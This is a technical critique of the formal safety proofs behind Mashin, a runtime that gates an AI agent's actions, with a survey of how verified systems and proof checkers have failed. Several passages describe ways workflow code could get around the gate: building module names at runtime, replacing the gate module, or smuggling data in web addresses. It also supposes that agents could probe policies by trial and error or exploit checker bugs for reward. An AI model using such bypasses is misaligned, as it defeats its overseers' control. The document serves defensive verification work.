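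Hamlen and his co-authors also corrected the earlier result. A policy must be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it, but not every safety property is enforceable. A monitor may be unable to observe the relevant events, or it may lack the computing power to prevent a violation. Consider the policy "never send anyone the code of a program that halts". A violation happens at a definite moment, so this is a safety property, but a monitor would have to solve the halting problem to know which messages to block. Checking a single request against a policy can therefore still be undecidable.

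McCann's reply to Rice's theorem is that his gate checks directives instead of programs. A directive is structured data, and checking whether it has the required capability is a simple lookup. The reply is sound, but it also applies to any monitor that can block actions. McCann says that such a monitor is a governance boundary, and in *Mechanized Foundations* he calls his own operator "structurally a runtime monitor". He says there that it differs from other monitors by covering every effect, but Rice's theorem doesn't address coverage.

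The reply also works only for simple questions. One of the 14 directives executes a command, which may start a script in a Turing-complete language. The gate can decide whether the agent may run commands, but it can't decide in general whether the script will delete a file, because that is a question about a program's behaviour.

McCann acknowledges that content filters avoid Rice's theorem by judging one output at a time, but objects that nobody can formally specify what makes a text harmful. This objection is serious, though it applies equally to a gate whose policy depends on whether an email is harmful.

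The policy language that McCann prints in *Effect-Transparent Governance* compares trust levels, looks up capabilities and combines the results with "and", "or" and "not", but it has no access to earlier events. It therefore can't express one of Schneider's examples, that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule needs two states, one before the first file read and one after. Basin (2012) also counts history-dependent access control among the policies that monitors can enforce.

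The same rule would stop the agent that smuggles data out in a web address if it applied to a database query instead of the file read. It would also stop harmless browsing after a query, since a monitor can prevent information flow only by enforcing a stricter policy. The safety theorem would still apply to a gate with such a rule, because the theorem holds whatever the checks return.

Mashin's *Research* page goes further than the paper, claiming that Rice's theorem proves the gap "permanent" for Turing-complete systems. If that were true without qualification, it would also apply to Mashin, whose language McCann says is Turing-complete.

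### Complete mediation

The inclusion E ⊆ G is close to a requirement that computer security has had for half a century. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which Hamlen and colleagues cite for the idea, described a reference monitor that stands between programs and the resources they use. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, used for every access, and small enough to analyse and test completely. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included complete mediation, which means checking that every access to every object is authorised, in their design principles for secure systems.

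McCann's theorem proves part of this for a model that includes programs that never stop, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. But Saltzer and Schroeder require a check of the particular access. The theorem can't establish that because McCann's check events don't name the directive.

McCann argues that engineers must build structural governance into a system from the start and can't add it later as a library or middleware. Earlier work on enforcement gives reason to doubt this. An operating system controls file access even for programs that weren't designed with a gate in mind. Hamlen and colleagues study program rewriting, which changes an untrusted program before it runs so that it can't violate the policy. An existing agent could also run in a sandbox whose only network connection goes through a gate. Engineers would then have to find and close every other route to the outside,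 whereas programs in McCann's model have no other route because their type contains no events for direct I/O.

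## What must be true of the running system for the proof to apply?

McCann's safety theorem is about trees that he defined in Rocq, whereas an AI workflow runs as processes on a server. The theorem applies to the server only if the server matches the definitions. McCann names four items in his trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: Rocq's proof checker, the libraries for interaction trees and parameterized coinduction, a runtime that faithfully implements the model, and the absence of hidden effects. Most of the ways the server could differ from the definitions fall under the third item, so the table divides it into separate assumptions. The table also includes the assumptions behind his claims about records and refusals.

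| Part | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Logic | Rocq's checker is correct, and the axioms behind the theorems are consistent |
| Ledger | Two different entries never have the same hash |
| Effects | A program affects the outside world only through the 14 kinds of directive |
| Timing | Nothing relevant changes between a check and the effect it permits |
| Refusal | A refused program does nothing further |
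| Decisions | The running checks give the answers that the specification prescribes |
| Gate | The runtime asks before every effect and obeys the answer |
| Program code | Workflow code cannot reach the network, files or other programs by itself |
| Platform | The compilers, the virtual machine, the operating system and the hardware work as expected |

The safety theorem doesn't need all of these conditions. For example, it holds whatever the checks return, so a wrong decision violates the user's policy without invalidating the theorem.

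### Axioms behind the theorems

McCann reports "zero admitted lemmas". In Rocq, a user can end an unfinished proof with the command *Admitted*, and Rocq then treats the statement as proved. McCann's repository automatically checks that no proof ends this way. But a user can also assume a statement without proof by using the command *Axiom*, and a count of admitted lemmas doesn't include axioms. For example, someone who declared 0 = 1 as an axiom could prove every theorem in the development in a few lines without admitting any lemmas.

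A better test is the command *Print Assumptions*, which lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, according to the chapter on vernacular commands in the Rocq Prover's manual. It also reports whether the proof relies on a place where someone switched off one of Rocq's checks, such as the guardedness test. If there is nothing to report, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context".

That message would not appear for at least one of McCann's theorems. In *Algebraic Semantics*, McCann proves that when two programs run in sequence, their trace is the trace of the first followed by the trace of the second. The proof uses *bisimulation_is_eq*, an axiom that any two bisimilar trees are equal. This lets a proof replace a tree with a bisimilar one anywhere, without first showing that the property in question holds for one whenever it holds for the other. A contributor to the forum thread *Indiscernibility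 of bisimilar coinductive values* explains that users can't prove such a statement in plain Coq, although it is provable in other type theories and is "a very reasonable axiom to assert".

The axiom comes with the Interaction Trees library. According to the library's documentation (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms), the developers export the axiom for convenience, don't rely on it elsewhere in the library, and think users are unlikely to need it. McCann could probably do without it too, by proving that his trace relation treats bisimilar trees alike.

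Anyone can check whether the main safety theorem also depends on the axiom by compiling the files in Mashin's public repository and running *Print Assumptions* on *governed_interp_safe*, the theorem's name in Rocq. McCann's list of trusted components includes the library but doesn't mention the axiom. He also uses the proof command *dependent destruction*, which usually brings in another standard axiom, that any two proofs of the same equation are equal. Readers should be able to see both axioms listed, though neither is a reason to doubt the theorems.

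Some assumptions don't appear in that list because they are premises of the theorem. Rocq lets a user state hypotheses within a section of a file, and when the section ends, it adds them as premises to every theorem that uses them. McCann's proof that his translated register machines compute the right results has four such premises, two of which require the memory service to store and recall values correctly. To apply the theorem to a real database, someone has to show that the database meets them.

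### The hash function in the ledger proof

Mashin records its checks and effects in a ledger. Each entry stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the recorded event, its data and the hash of the previous entry. McCann proves that if someone changes the event but leaves the stored hash as it was, the entry no longer passes inspection. The ledger proofs assume that the hash function is injective, meaning that different inputs always have different hashes, but this is false for the deployed system.

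No hash function with fixed-length outputs is injective on inputs of every length. SHA-256, which Mashin uses, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, but there are 2²⁵⁷ different 257-bit inputs, so some of them must share a hash. Strictly, then, the theorem doesn't apply to a ledger that uses SHA-256. McCann acknowledges that a real hash function offers only collision resistance, which means that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash in practice. He leaves connecting this weaker property to the theorem for future work.

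A small change to the theorem removes the premise. Let H be any hash function, and take an entry with event e, data d and previous hash p, which stores H(e, d, p). Suppose that a forger replaces e with a different event e′ and the entry still passes. Then

H(e′, d, p) = H(e, d, p)

so the forger has found two different inputs with the same hash. (This assumes, as McCann does, that different events have different encodings.) The new theorem is that anyone who tampers with an entry undetected has found a collision. It holds for every hash function, including SHA-256, for which nobody is known to have found one.

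Both versions cover only a forger who does not change the stored hash. Someone who controls the whole ledger can change an event, then recompute its hash and every later entry, producing a valid chain. This can be detected only if someone else saved a later entry's hash before the change.

### Where the model is simpler than the machine

A program in the model can request only the 14 kinds of directive. If engineers add another kind to the runtime, they also have to add it to the Rocq files and recompile the proofs, or the theorem will apply only to the older system. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) includes a directive for streaming a language model's answer, and the program he tests for CODE steps emits one called *code_eval*, but neither name is among the 14. These directives may be on the list under other names, but if they aren't, the theorem doesn't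 cover them.

A program can also reveal information without requesting anything, for example by how long it runs. McCann excludes such side channels from the model, along with hardware faults and compromised machines.

The model also describes a single sequential program, in which only silent steps occur between the last check and the start of the effect. On a real server, an administrator may withdraw a permission just after PermissionCheck returns yes. The effect still happens after all four checks have returned yes, as the stricter predicate requires, but the program no longer has permission when it acts.

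Running several programs at once causes another difficulty, because their combined log can break the rules even when each program follows them. Suppose program A passes its four checks, the server then refuses a request from program B, and A sends its message. In the combined log, the answer just before the message is no, which violates even the rule that the latest answer before each effect must be yes. An auditor would need to know which program each event belongs to, but the events in the model don't include that information. McCann lists concurrency as future work.

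The model and the real system also handle refusal differently. In the model, a refused program enters *spin* and never does anything again. In the real system, according to McCann's *Algebraic Semantics*, the runtime detects a refusal by a timeout. His *Certified Purity* describes a pipeline that returns a refusal together with the reason for it.

A timeout doesn't show whether a request was refused or is only slow. If the time runs out while a payment is in progress, the runtime may report a refusal even though the payment goes through, and a program that tries again will pay twice.

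Returning an error after a refusal is clearer than falling into *spin*, and the safety proof still holds. Suppose Gov takes a silent step after a refusal and then returns an error to the program. In the proof for the predicate that counts checks, the new case is the pair (0, Tau W(t′)), where t′ is what the program does after the error. That pair is already in the set R, so the rest of the proof stays the same. (Rocq has not checked this variant.) However, an agent that receives an error can try something else, and so can look for gaps in the policy by trial and error, which is impossible if the program falls into *spin* after its first refusal.

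### Which code comes from Rocq

Mashin's runtime is written in Elixir and runs on the Erlang virtual machine. To link the model to this runtime, McCann wrote a more concrete specification in Rocq. Its central function, *interp_directive*, takes a directive, the program's trust level (one of six, from untrusted to system), the program's declared capabilities and the hash of the last ledger entry. The function looks up which capability the directive needs, checks whether the program may use it, and returns either a new hash or a reason for refusal. It has no counterpart to PhaseValidation or PreHooks.

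Two theorems are supposed to connect this function to *gov_safe*. The first is that whenever *interp_directive* allows a directive, the directive's governed tree satisfies *gov_safe*. This would be true even if *interp_directive* allowed everything, because the main theorem already shows that every governed tree satisfies *gov_safe*. The second is that a denied directive leads to no I/O.

McCann concludes that if the runtime agrees with the specification, it satisfies *gov_safe*. This doesn't follow, because a runtime could reach the right decision on every directive and still perform the effect before checking whether it is allowed. Ruling this out requires a refinement proof, which shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. McCann has no such proof for the runtime.

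McCann uses extraction, in which Rocq automatically translates functions into ordinary code, here OCaml. The translation drops the proofs and keeps the computation. He extracts *interp_directive* and the functions that compare trust levels and combine sets of capabilities. The result, called Kore, runs inside the runtime and makes the permission decisions. So when Rocq has checked that untrusted code may not make web requests, the function that enforces this is a translation of the one in the theorem.

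However, the extracted functions he lists don't include Gov and *interp*, which the safety theorem is about. Handwritten Elixir code asks Kore for a decision, waits for the answer and then performs the effect. The safety theorem depends on the order of question and effect, which this code determines. Extraction protects only the content of the answers, which doesn't matter to the theorem.

The extraction tool and the OCaml compiler must also preserve the meaning of the functions. A bridge written in C must correctly convert data between Erlang and OCaml, and McCann states that it is unverified. If the bridge confused two trust levels, Kore would compute a correct answer for the wrong input. A memory error in the bridge could damage the whole virtual machine, because Erlang runs such native code inside its own process without restrictions.

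If the runtime can't load Kore, it falls back to an Elixir version of the same functions. This keeps the service available, but it then makes decisions without the extracted code. A customer paying for proved decisions would want at least an alarm when this happens.

### What the tests support

Where there is no proof, McCann offers tests. In a property-based test, a tool generates random inputs and checks that some stated property holds for each. He translated the Rocq specification by hand into a 148-line Elixir program, which he uses only for testing, and tested seven properties with 10,000 random inputs each:

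1. The specification and the runtime allow and refuse the same directives.
2. A higher trust level never removes a permission.
3. The runtime never refuses to record a step, broadcast a message or emit an event.
4. Equal inputs give equal hashes in the specification and the runtime.
5. A refused directive stops the sequence it belongs to.
6. The two highest trust levels may use every directive.
7. Every directive has an entry in the table of capabilities.

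There are also 36 conformance tests, one for each of 36 Rocq theorems about the specification. Each test checks that the runtime's behavior matches the theorem on particular inputs, though the theorem covers all inputs.

McCann's papers give conflicting accounts of what the random tests compared. The main part of *Mechanized Foundations* describes a comparison with the runtime itself, but the conclusion states that the tests used a reference interpreter in Elixir, "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the Erlang virtual machine). *Algebraic Semantics* describes a three-way comparison between Kore, the Elixir interpreter and the Elixir translation of the specification. The tests must have run at least some of the runtime's own code, because they found a bug in it.

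The bug appeared on random input 188, in which a program at the second-lowest trust level, called "tested", requested to run a command. The specification allowed the request, but the runtime refused it. The runtime's interpreter looked for a capability named *compute.exec*, but its table of capabilities contained only *compute.code.execute*, so the check could never succeed. Each part was internally consistent, and unit tests of the separate parts had missed the mismatch. McCann fixed the bug by adding the missing name to the table.

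This result supports the method, but the bug was harmless for safety, since the runtime blocked something it should have allowed, and the fix made it more permissive. A difference between the runtime and the specification also doesn't show which is wrong. McCann decided in favour of the specification, but whether programs at that trust level should run commands at all is a policy question.

After the fix, the tests found no disagreements. If a fraction p of all test inputs led to one, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 independent inputs would be

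(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This is below 5% when p is above about 0.03%, or one input in 3,300, so for each property we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that. McCann's usual figure of 70,000 inputs would give a limit of about 0.004%, but we can't combine the inputs from the seven groups of tests because each group checks something different. On a server that handles a million requests a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 wrong decisions daily, if real requests resembled the test inputs.

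The 0.03% limit applies only to inputs from McCann's random generator, and an attacker's requests do not resemble those inputs. Suppose the runtime makes a mistake only when a request contains one particular 64-bit number. The chance that 10,000 random inputs include that number is less than one in a quadrillion, yet an attacker who has read the code can send it on the first attempt. To a lesser degree, the limit is also unreliable for an AI agent that keeps varying its requests until one works.

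The permission decisions can be tested completely. There are 14 directives, 6 trust levels and 8 capabilities that a program may or may not declare, so the specification distinguishes at most 14 × 6 × 2⁸ = 21,504 cases, fewer than the number of random inputs McCann has already run. McCann reports an exhaustive comparison of Kore with the Elixir implementation over all combinations of trust level and capability, so no statistical argument is needed for those decisions.

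Even a complete comparison would miss two kinds of error. First, McCann modelled the specification on the runtime's own tables, so a mistake he copied from the tables into the specification produces no disagreement. Second, the tests start from a directive and compare decisions about it, so they miss code that opens a network connection without issuing a directive.

### Keeping program code away from effects

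In Rocq, a program's type rules out direct I/O, but Elixir modules have no such type. Mashin's original safeguard was to inspect which other modules the workflow code imports and to reject code that imports anything capable of I/O. In *Certified Purity*, McCann lists five ways around this check. Workflow code can

- call a function whose name it puts together while running,
- evaluate a piece of text as Elixir code,
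- load a native library,
- start an external program, or
- load compiled code from elsewhere.

In McCann's example, a module imports nothing suspicious, but while running it builds the name of Erlang's web client, *httpc*, from shorter pieces of text and uses the client to send a request. A stricter inspection could reject every module that might do this, but he expects it would also reject most ordinary Elixir code.

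McCann's solution is to compile workflow code to WebAssembly, a portable code format. A WebAssembly module must declare every outside function it uses, and it can't call any others. A certifier compares this import list with a whitelist of functions that McCann considers pure. Each of these functions either computes something or adds a directive to a list without carrying it out. If every import is on the whitelist, the certifier signs a certificate that contains a hash of the module. When the runtime loads the module, a gate checks the signature and the hash, then reads the import list again and compares it with the current whitelist. This takes about 50 microseconds.

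If a module has no function for opening connections, it can't open one, whatever it computes. The gate therefore doesn't have to predict what the code will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. McCann's proof is on paper, not in Rocq, and "certified" refers to the signed certificates.

The approach replaces trust in the workflow code with trust in five components:

- the WebAssembly runtime, a program called Wasmtime
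- the code behind the whitelisted functions
- the whitelist itself
- the gate
- the interpreter that carries out the directives

By McCann's count, users had to trust about 37 modules with 17,000 lines of code before this change, plus any module added later, so having to trust five fixed components is a clear improvement.

The weakest assumption is probably that the whitelisted functions are pure, because only human reviewers check their code. For example, the module McCann follows from source code to execution imports four functions, including *log*. He defines a pure function as one that performs no I/O and changes nothing outside the module's memory, so *log* isn't pure if it writes to a file or a console. His proof that the whitelisted functions are pure goes through them by category, but it has no category for logging. A log message is a minor effect, but a module could put confidential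 data in one.

McCann also warns that anyone who steals the certifier's key could sign arbitrary modules and get past the gate. But the gate, as he defines it, reads the import list itself, so it would reject a module with a forbidden import even if the signature were valid. The theft would matter more if a version of the gate relied on the certificate and skipped that step.

For programs that call other companies' programs, McCann adds a signed record in which the other company's server describes its software and whitelist. The signature shows which key signed the description but not whether the description is true, so the caller has to trust whoever runs that server. McCann leaves open whether two companies' guarantees combine into one for the whole run.

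The main limit is coverage. McCann built and measured four such modules, which he calls Tier 1. There is no compiler from Elixir to WebAssembly, so workflow code in Elixir stays in Tier 2, where Mashin only inspects the imports. Mashin does not inspect experimental code, which is in Tier 3. McCann claims the stronger guarantee only for runs in which all the workflow code is Tier 1.

Even that may be too generous if Elixir workflow code runs in the same virtual machine. McCann says such code can load compiled modules while it runs, and Erlang allows a newly loaded module to replace an old one of the same name. A malicious Tier 2 module could therefore in principle replace the gate, and every later Tier 1 run would depend on the replacement. Moving all workflow code into a separate operating-system process without network access would prevent this. McCann proposes a similar split for the WebAssembly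 modules as a future improvement.

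## How have verified systems failed, and how can the gap be narrowed?

Other systems with machine-checked proofs have relied on the same kinds of assumptions as Mashin, and some of those assumptions were false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) used random programs to test eleven compilers, including CompCert, which has a correctness proof in Rocq. Almost all the bugs in the verified systems were in parts that the proofs assumed were correct or did not cover. Proof checkers also have bugs, and developers fixed several serious ones in 2026.

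### Two searches for bugs

Two of the systems in the 2017 study, IronFleet and Verdi, keep a service running when some of its servers crash by using a protocol through which the servers agree on the order of requests. The third, Chapar, is a data store designed to provide causal consistency, meaning that anyone who has seen an effect can also see its cause. Verdi and Chapar have proofs in Coq. IronFleet uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier searches for proofs automatically.

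Fonseca and his co-authors read the code and specifications. They also ran the servers while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets and caused disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They searched for more than eight months, looking especially for mistakes in the protocols, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program could pass verification |
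| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make incorrect programs appear verified, and one made the prover crash |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang |

None of the bugs found in the three verified research prototypes was in a protocol, whereas a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified protocol can fail only if the code contains a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it. They don't compare total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample.

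Yang and his colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so they didn't need to know the correct one in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

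CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six were in its front end, which prepares the source code and had not been proved correct at the time. Two came from an error in the model of a processor, and there were also a handful of crashes. Csmith found no bugs in the optimizing passes, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, even after about six years of processor time. This result doesn't cover floating-point numbers, recursion or strings, which Csmith didn't generate.

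### Specifications that allow too much

A client that gets no reply will often send its request again. If the server has already carried out the first request, it has to recognise the duplicate, or a customer may pay twice. IronFleet's server did recognise duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and his co-authors disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers confirmed the finding but didn't consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the consistency property they had proved didn't cover duplicates. They added a comment to the code to say so.

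Chapar had a simpler mistake in one of its example programs, in which a user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program confirmed that the post was there, but then checked for the post again instead of the photo, so the second check could never fail. McCann's printed safety rules have a similar fault, since nothing that happens after the first governance check can violate them.

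Developers can find such gaps by negative testing, which means deliberately breaking the program and checking whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly disables pieces of Dafny code and tried it on three functions in IronFleet. The tool found a change that turned off duplicate detection and still passed verification after an average of 18 attempts on one function, 377 on another and 8,015 on the third.

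The operator *Ignore*, which asks for permission and disregards the answer, is a negative test of McCann's theorem. McCann could add more such tests by removing one check from Gov at a time, or by moving a check after the effect. This takes more work in Rocq than in Dafny. If the old proof stops compiling after such a change, the theorem may still be true, so someone has to look for a new proof or a counterexample.

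### False assumptions about the environment

CompCert's proof includes a model of the processor that will run the compiled program. The PowerPC model let one instruction move the stack pointer by any amount, although the real instruction stores that amount in only 16 bits. CompCert produced an instruction with the value −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected it, so no faulty program ran.

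In Chapar, the wrong assumption was about the network. Its algorithms require reliable delivery, but its servers sent updates by UDP, which may lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the "NA" packet again, and the server applied it. A third client could now read "Reply" but not the "Request" that had caused it, which violates causal consistency. Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the model, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

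Verdi's proof was correct but assumed unlimited memory, so it did not rule out a crash in code that Coq had generated. When a server came back online, another server used a recursive function to list the log entries the first had missed, and each entry took up memory on the stack. If the returning server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of stack and crashed the healthy server. The returning server could then request the entries from the next server and crash it too, until the whole service was down.

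Kore, the part of Mashin that decides permissions, is also extracted from Rocq. It handles one directive at a time, so it is unlikely to run out of stack in this way. But McCann's theorems about its decisions are not evidence about its memory use.

### Unverified code next to the proof

Most of the bugs in the shim layer were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's server was written to receive each client request in one piece, so it crashed when TCP split one. The server also lost data if it crashed while saving its state, because it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk. If it later failed to open the saved state, perhaps because the computer was briefly short of memory, it treated the state as missing and answered clients as if all the saved operations had never happened.

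Another bug let clients inject commands. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't escape them inside arguments, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server executed both and sent two replies, and later requests then received the wrong replies.

In Mashin, the unverified code in the same position is the Elixir code that performs effects and the C bridge to Kore. If this code passed directives as lines of text, a language model could put a line break in a web address and turn one approved request into two. Nothing in McCann's papers suggests that Mashin has this bug, but his safety theorem wouldn't rule it out.

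A Chapar bug came from OCaml's standard library. When a message was too big to send, the library kept the beginning of it in a buffer and later put it in front of other messages. As a result, servers could store commands that no client had sent. The library's documentation didn't mention this behaviour.

CompCert's front end mistranslated the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program returned 0 (false). After Yang and his co-authors reported such bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused trouble.

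Developers can shrink the unverified part, as CompCert's did, and test what remains. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three distributed systems and no bugs in its shim layer. The bugs were in specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines, so intensive testing is practical. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

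### Bugs in the checker

For a time, IronFleet's build tool could approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The tool read only the first message of the verifier's output, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The downloadable version of IronFleet also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. Together, the two bugs meant a build could succeed when the prover had checked nothing. A simple precaution is to include a false theorem in every build and raise an alarm if the tools accept it. McCann could use "unchecked I/O is safe" as the false theorem.

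These bugs were outside the prover, but the core of a proof assistant can also have bugs. Rocq's developers keep a list of critical bugs since version 8.0. Debian's copy of the list for version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one that probably nobody could have exploited. Most of the unfixed bugs take a specially made file or very unusual code to trigger.

Five of the fixed bugs concern guardedness, the test meant to reject invalid circular proofs. One affected coinductive proofs nested inside each other and was present in every release series from 8.0 to 8.4, until Maxime Dénès fixed it in April 2014. McCann's main proof is also nested, but he used the much later version 8.19.2, and paco puts the guard into the statement to be proved. Another bug made Rocq's guard test contradict the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, which many users consider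 harmless. Anyone using the two together could prove any statement, including false ones.

Rocq also needs a guard test for ordinary recursion, to check that each recursive call works on a smaller part of the input. Without this test, a user could prove 0 = 1, just as with unguarded coinduction.

Three bugs in this test became public in 2026. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes how a recursive function can hide a forbidden call by passing itself to another recursive function. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* concerns functions that use an equation to rewrite their input's type. McCann's version is in the affected range for both. It predates the third bug, described in VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, where the test overlooks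 calls between functions that call each other but not themselves.

These bugs require unusual definitions, so they probably don't affect McCann's theorems. He could check by recompiling his files with a newer version. According to Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora moved to Rocq 9.3.0 in October to deal with a bug in how Rocq handled recursive functions passed as arguments.

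One of the bugs still open in the 8.20 list affects *Print Assumptions*, the command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. VulnCheck describes how to switch off one of Rocq's safety checks, prove a falsehood, and still have the command list no assumptions. Rocq's separate checker, *coqchk*, rejects the resulting file, so anyone auditing McCann's proofs should run both *Print Assumptions* and *coqchk*.

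Lean, another widely used proof assistant, had a bug in July 2026 that could make it accept any theorem. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), credit Patrick Hulin with finding it with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker had to run a malicious program inside Lean to exploit the bug, and anyone who could do that already had easier ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

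Six days later, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the fix for a worse bug, found by Ramana Kumar, which could get past comparator as well. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Kumar used it to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because it had a different bug that the proof also exploited. Checking the proof's axioms wouldn't have revealed the problem, because according to NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail* the bug allows a proof of a falsehood that uses no axioms.

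A second checker protects well against accidents, since a proof that wasn't written to exploit bugs is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both checkers. It protects less well against someone who studies both programs for weaknesses. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might also search for such bugs.

Shared tests can help narrow the gap. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* gives checkers a file with a wrong rule for reasoning about natural numbers, which they should reject. A checker fails the test if it compares the rules in the file with themselves instead of working out the correct rules independently.

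### Proofs that reach the running code

McCann has no refinement proof linking his model to the runtime. The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, an operating-system kernel written in C. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his co-authors proved that its C code refines an abstract specification. They did this by proving that the C code refines an intermediate specification, derived from a Haskell prototype, and that the intermediate specification refines the abstract one. Both proofs use simulation.

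This proof still assumed that the C compiler was correct, and Yang and colleagues point out that an incorrect compiler can undermine such proofs. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed most of this risk by proving that the kernel's machine code matches its C code. Users still have to trust the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and some handwritten assembly code.

Refinement preserves safety properties of single runs, but it doesn't always preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a program to print either 0 or 1. A program that always prints a secret bit refines this specification, because each of its runs is allowed, yet it reveals the secret.

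CompCert's proof covers every program it compiles. If the source program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. In that case, if the source program runs forever, so does the compiled one. Yang and his co-authors found some compilers that made endless programs stop.

A compiler's correctness proof must explicitly rule out a compiled program that stops when its source would loop forever. An optimizer may delete an instruction, so the proof must let the compiled program match one step of the source program by doing nothing. Without a further condition, a program that has already stopped could match an endless silent loop by doing nothing at every step. CompCert's proof therefore uses a quantity that gets smaller whenever the compiled program does nothing. The quantity can't shrink forever, so the compiled program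 must eventually take a step if the source keeps running.

The most relevant precedent for McCann is a small network server that Xia and colleagues mention as an example of verified interactive software. In 2019, Nicolas Koh and colleagues published a proof in Coq that the server, written in C, satisfies a specification written as an interaction tree. The specification describes a server that handles one client at a time, but the C program handles several connections at once, so they also had to prove that clients can't tell the difference. The proof still relies on assumptions about the operating system's network functions. McCann also has an interaction tree, but no such proof for his Elixir code.

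Developers can generate more of their code instead of writing it by hand and proving it correct. Rocq's usual extraction tool has no correctness proof, but in 2024 Yannick Forster, Matthieu Sozeau and Nicolas Tabareau presented an extraction to OCaml that they had verified in Rocq. Its users no longer need to trust the extraction step, though they still need to trust the part of the OCaml compiler that produces the final program.

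McCann could also extract more of his model, including Gov. Interaction trees are suitable for extraction, and Xia and colleagues run extracted trees by supplying the handlers from outside Coq. Mashin could then run the governed tree with a short program like this:

```
run (Ret r)        = return r
run (Tau t)        = run t
run (Vis check k)  = get the answer, then run (k answer)
run (Vis io k)     = perform the event, then run (k result)
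```

The order of checks and effects would then come from the Rocq definition, but someone would still have to inspect these four lines and the code that performs each event. Mashin should extract the variant of Gov that returns an error after a refusal, since *spin* would make the program loop forever. Running time is unlikely to be a problem. In 50 runs, McCann measured a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the present checks and 0.24 without them, so any delay from the checks was too small for this measurement to detect.

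Mashin would still need WebAssembly modules or some other form of isolation to stop workflow code from bypassing the tree.

### Testing a model against production code

A proof about production code can take a lot of work, and developers may have to redo it when the code changes. Amazon took a less laborious approach with Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Its developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved theorems about the model. Customers use a separate program written in Rust. In a process called differential testing, the developers generate large numbers of random rules and requests and check that the model and the Rust program give the same answers.

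A program like Cedar could also decide which tools an AI agent may use, because a tool call has a caller, an action and a target, like a request to open a file. But as with Kore, a correct decision doesn't help if the surrounding code can make the call without running the check.

Differential testing works best when the two programs are unlikely to share mistakes. In their tests, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, which they attribute to differences in the compilers' internal designs. McCann's specification and runtime are more closely related because he modelled one on the other. The comparison would be stronger if someone else wrote the specification from the written policy without looking at the runtime.

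### McCann's comparison with seL4 and s2n

McCann states that his tests meet "the same evidentiary standard used by seL4 and s2n", two of the best-known verification projects (s2n is Amazon's library for encrypted internet connections). But both projects proved properties of the code that runs, as the following table shows.

| Project | Proved about the code | Tested or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code, and later the machine code, refines the specification | Hardware, startup code and some assembly code |
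| s2n | Selected parts of the C code match their specifications | The rest of the library and the C compiler |
| Cedar | Nothing directly, since the theorems are about the Lean model | Agreement between the model and the Rust program |
| Mashin | Properties of the permission functions before extraction | Extraction, the C bridge and the Elixir code that performs effects |

In 2018, Andrey Chudnov and his co-authors reported that they had verified s2n's code for authenticating messages, generating random numbers and conducting the opening exchange of a connection. Unlike random tests, their tool covers every possible input of a given size. It runs the C code on symbols that stand for those inputs and proves that the results match the specification. They set the tool to repeat the proofs automatically whenever a developer changes the code.

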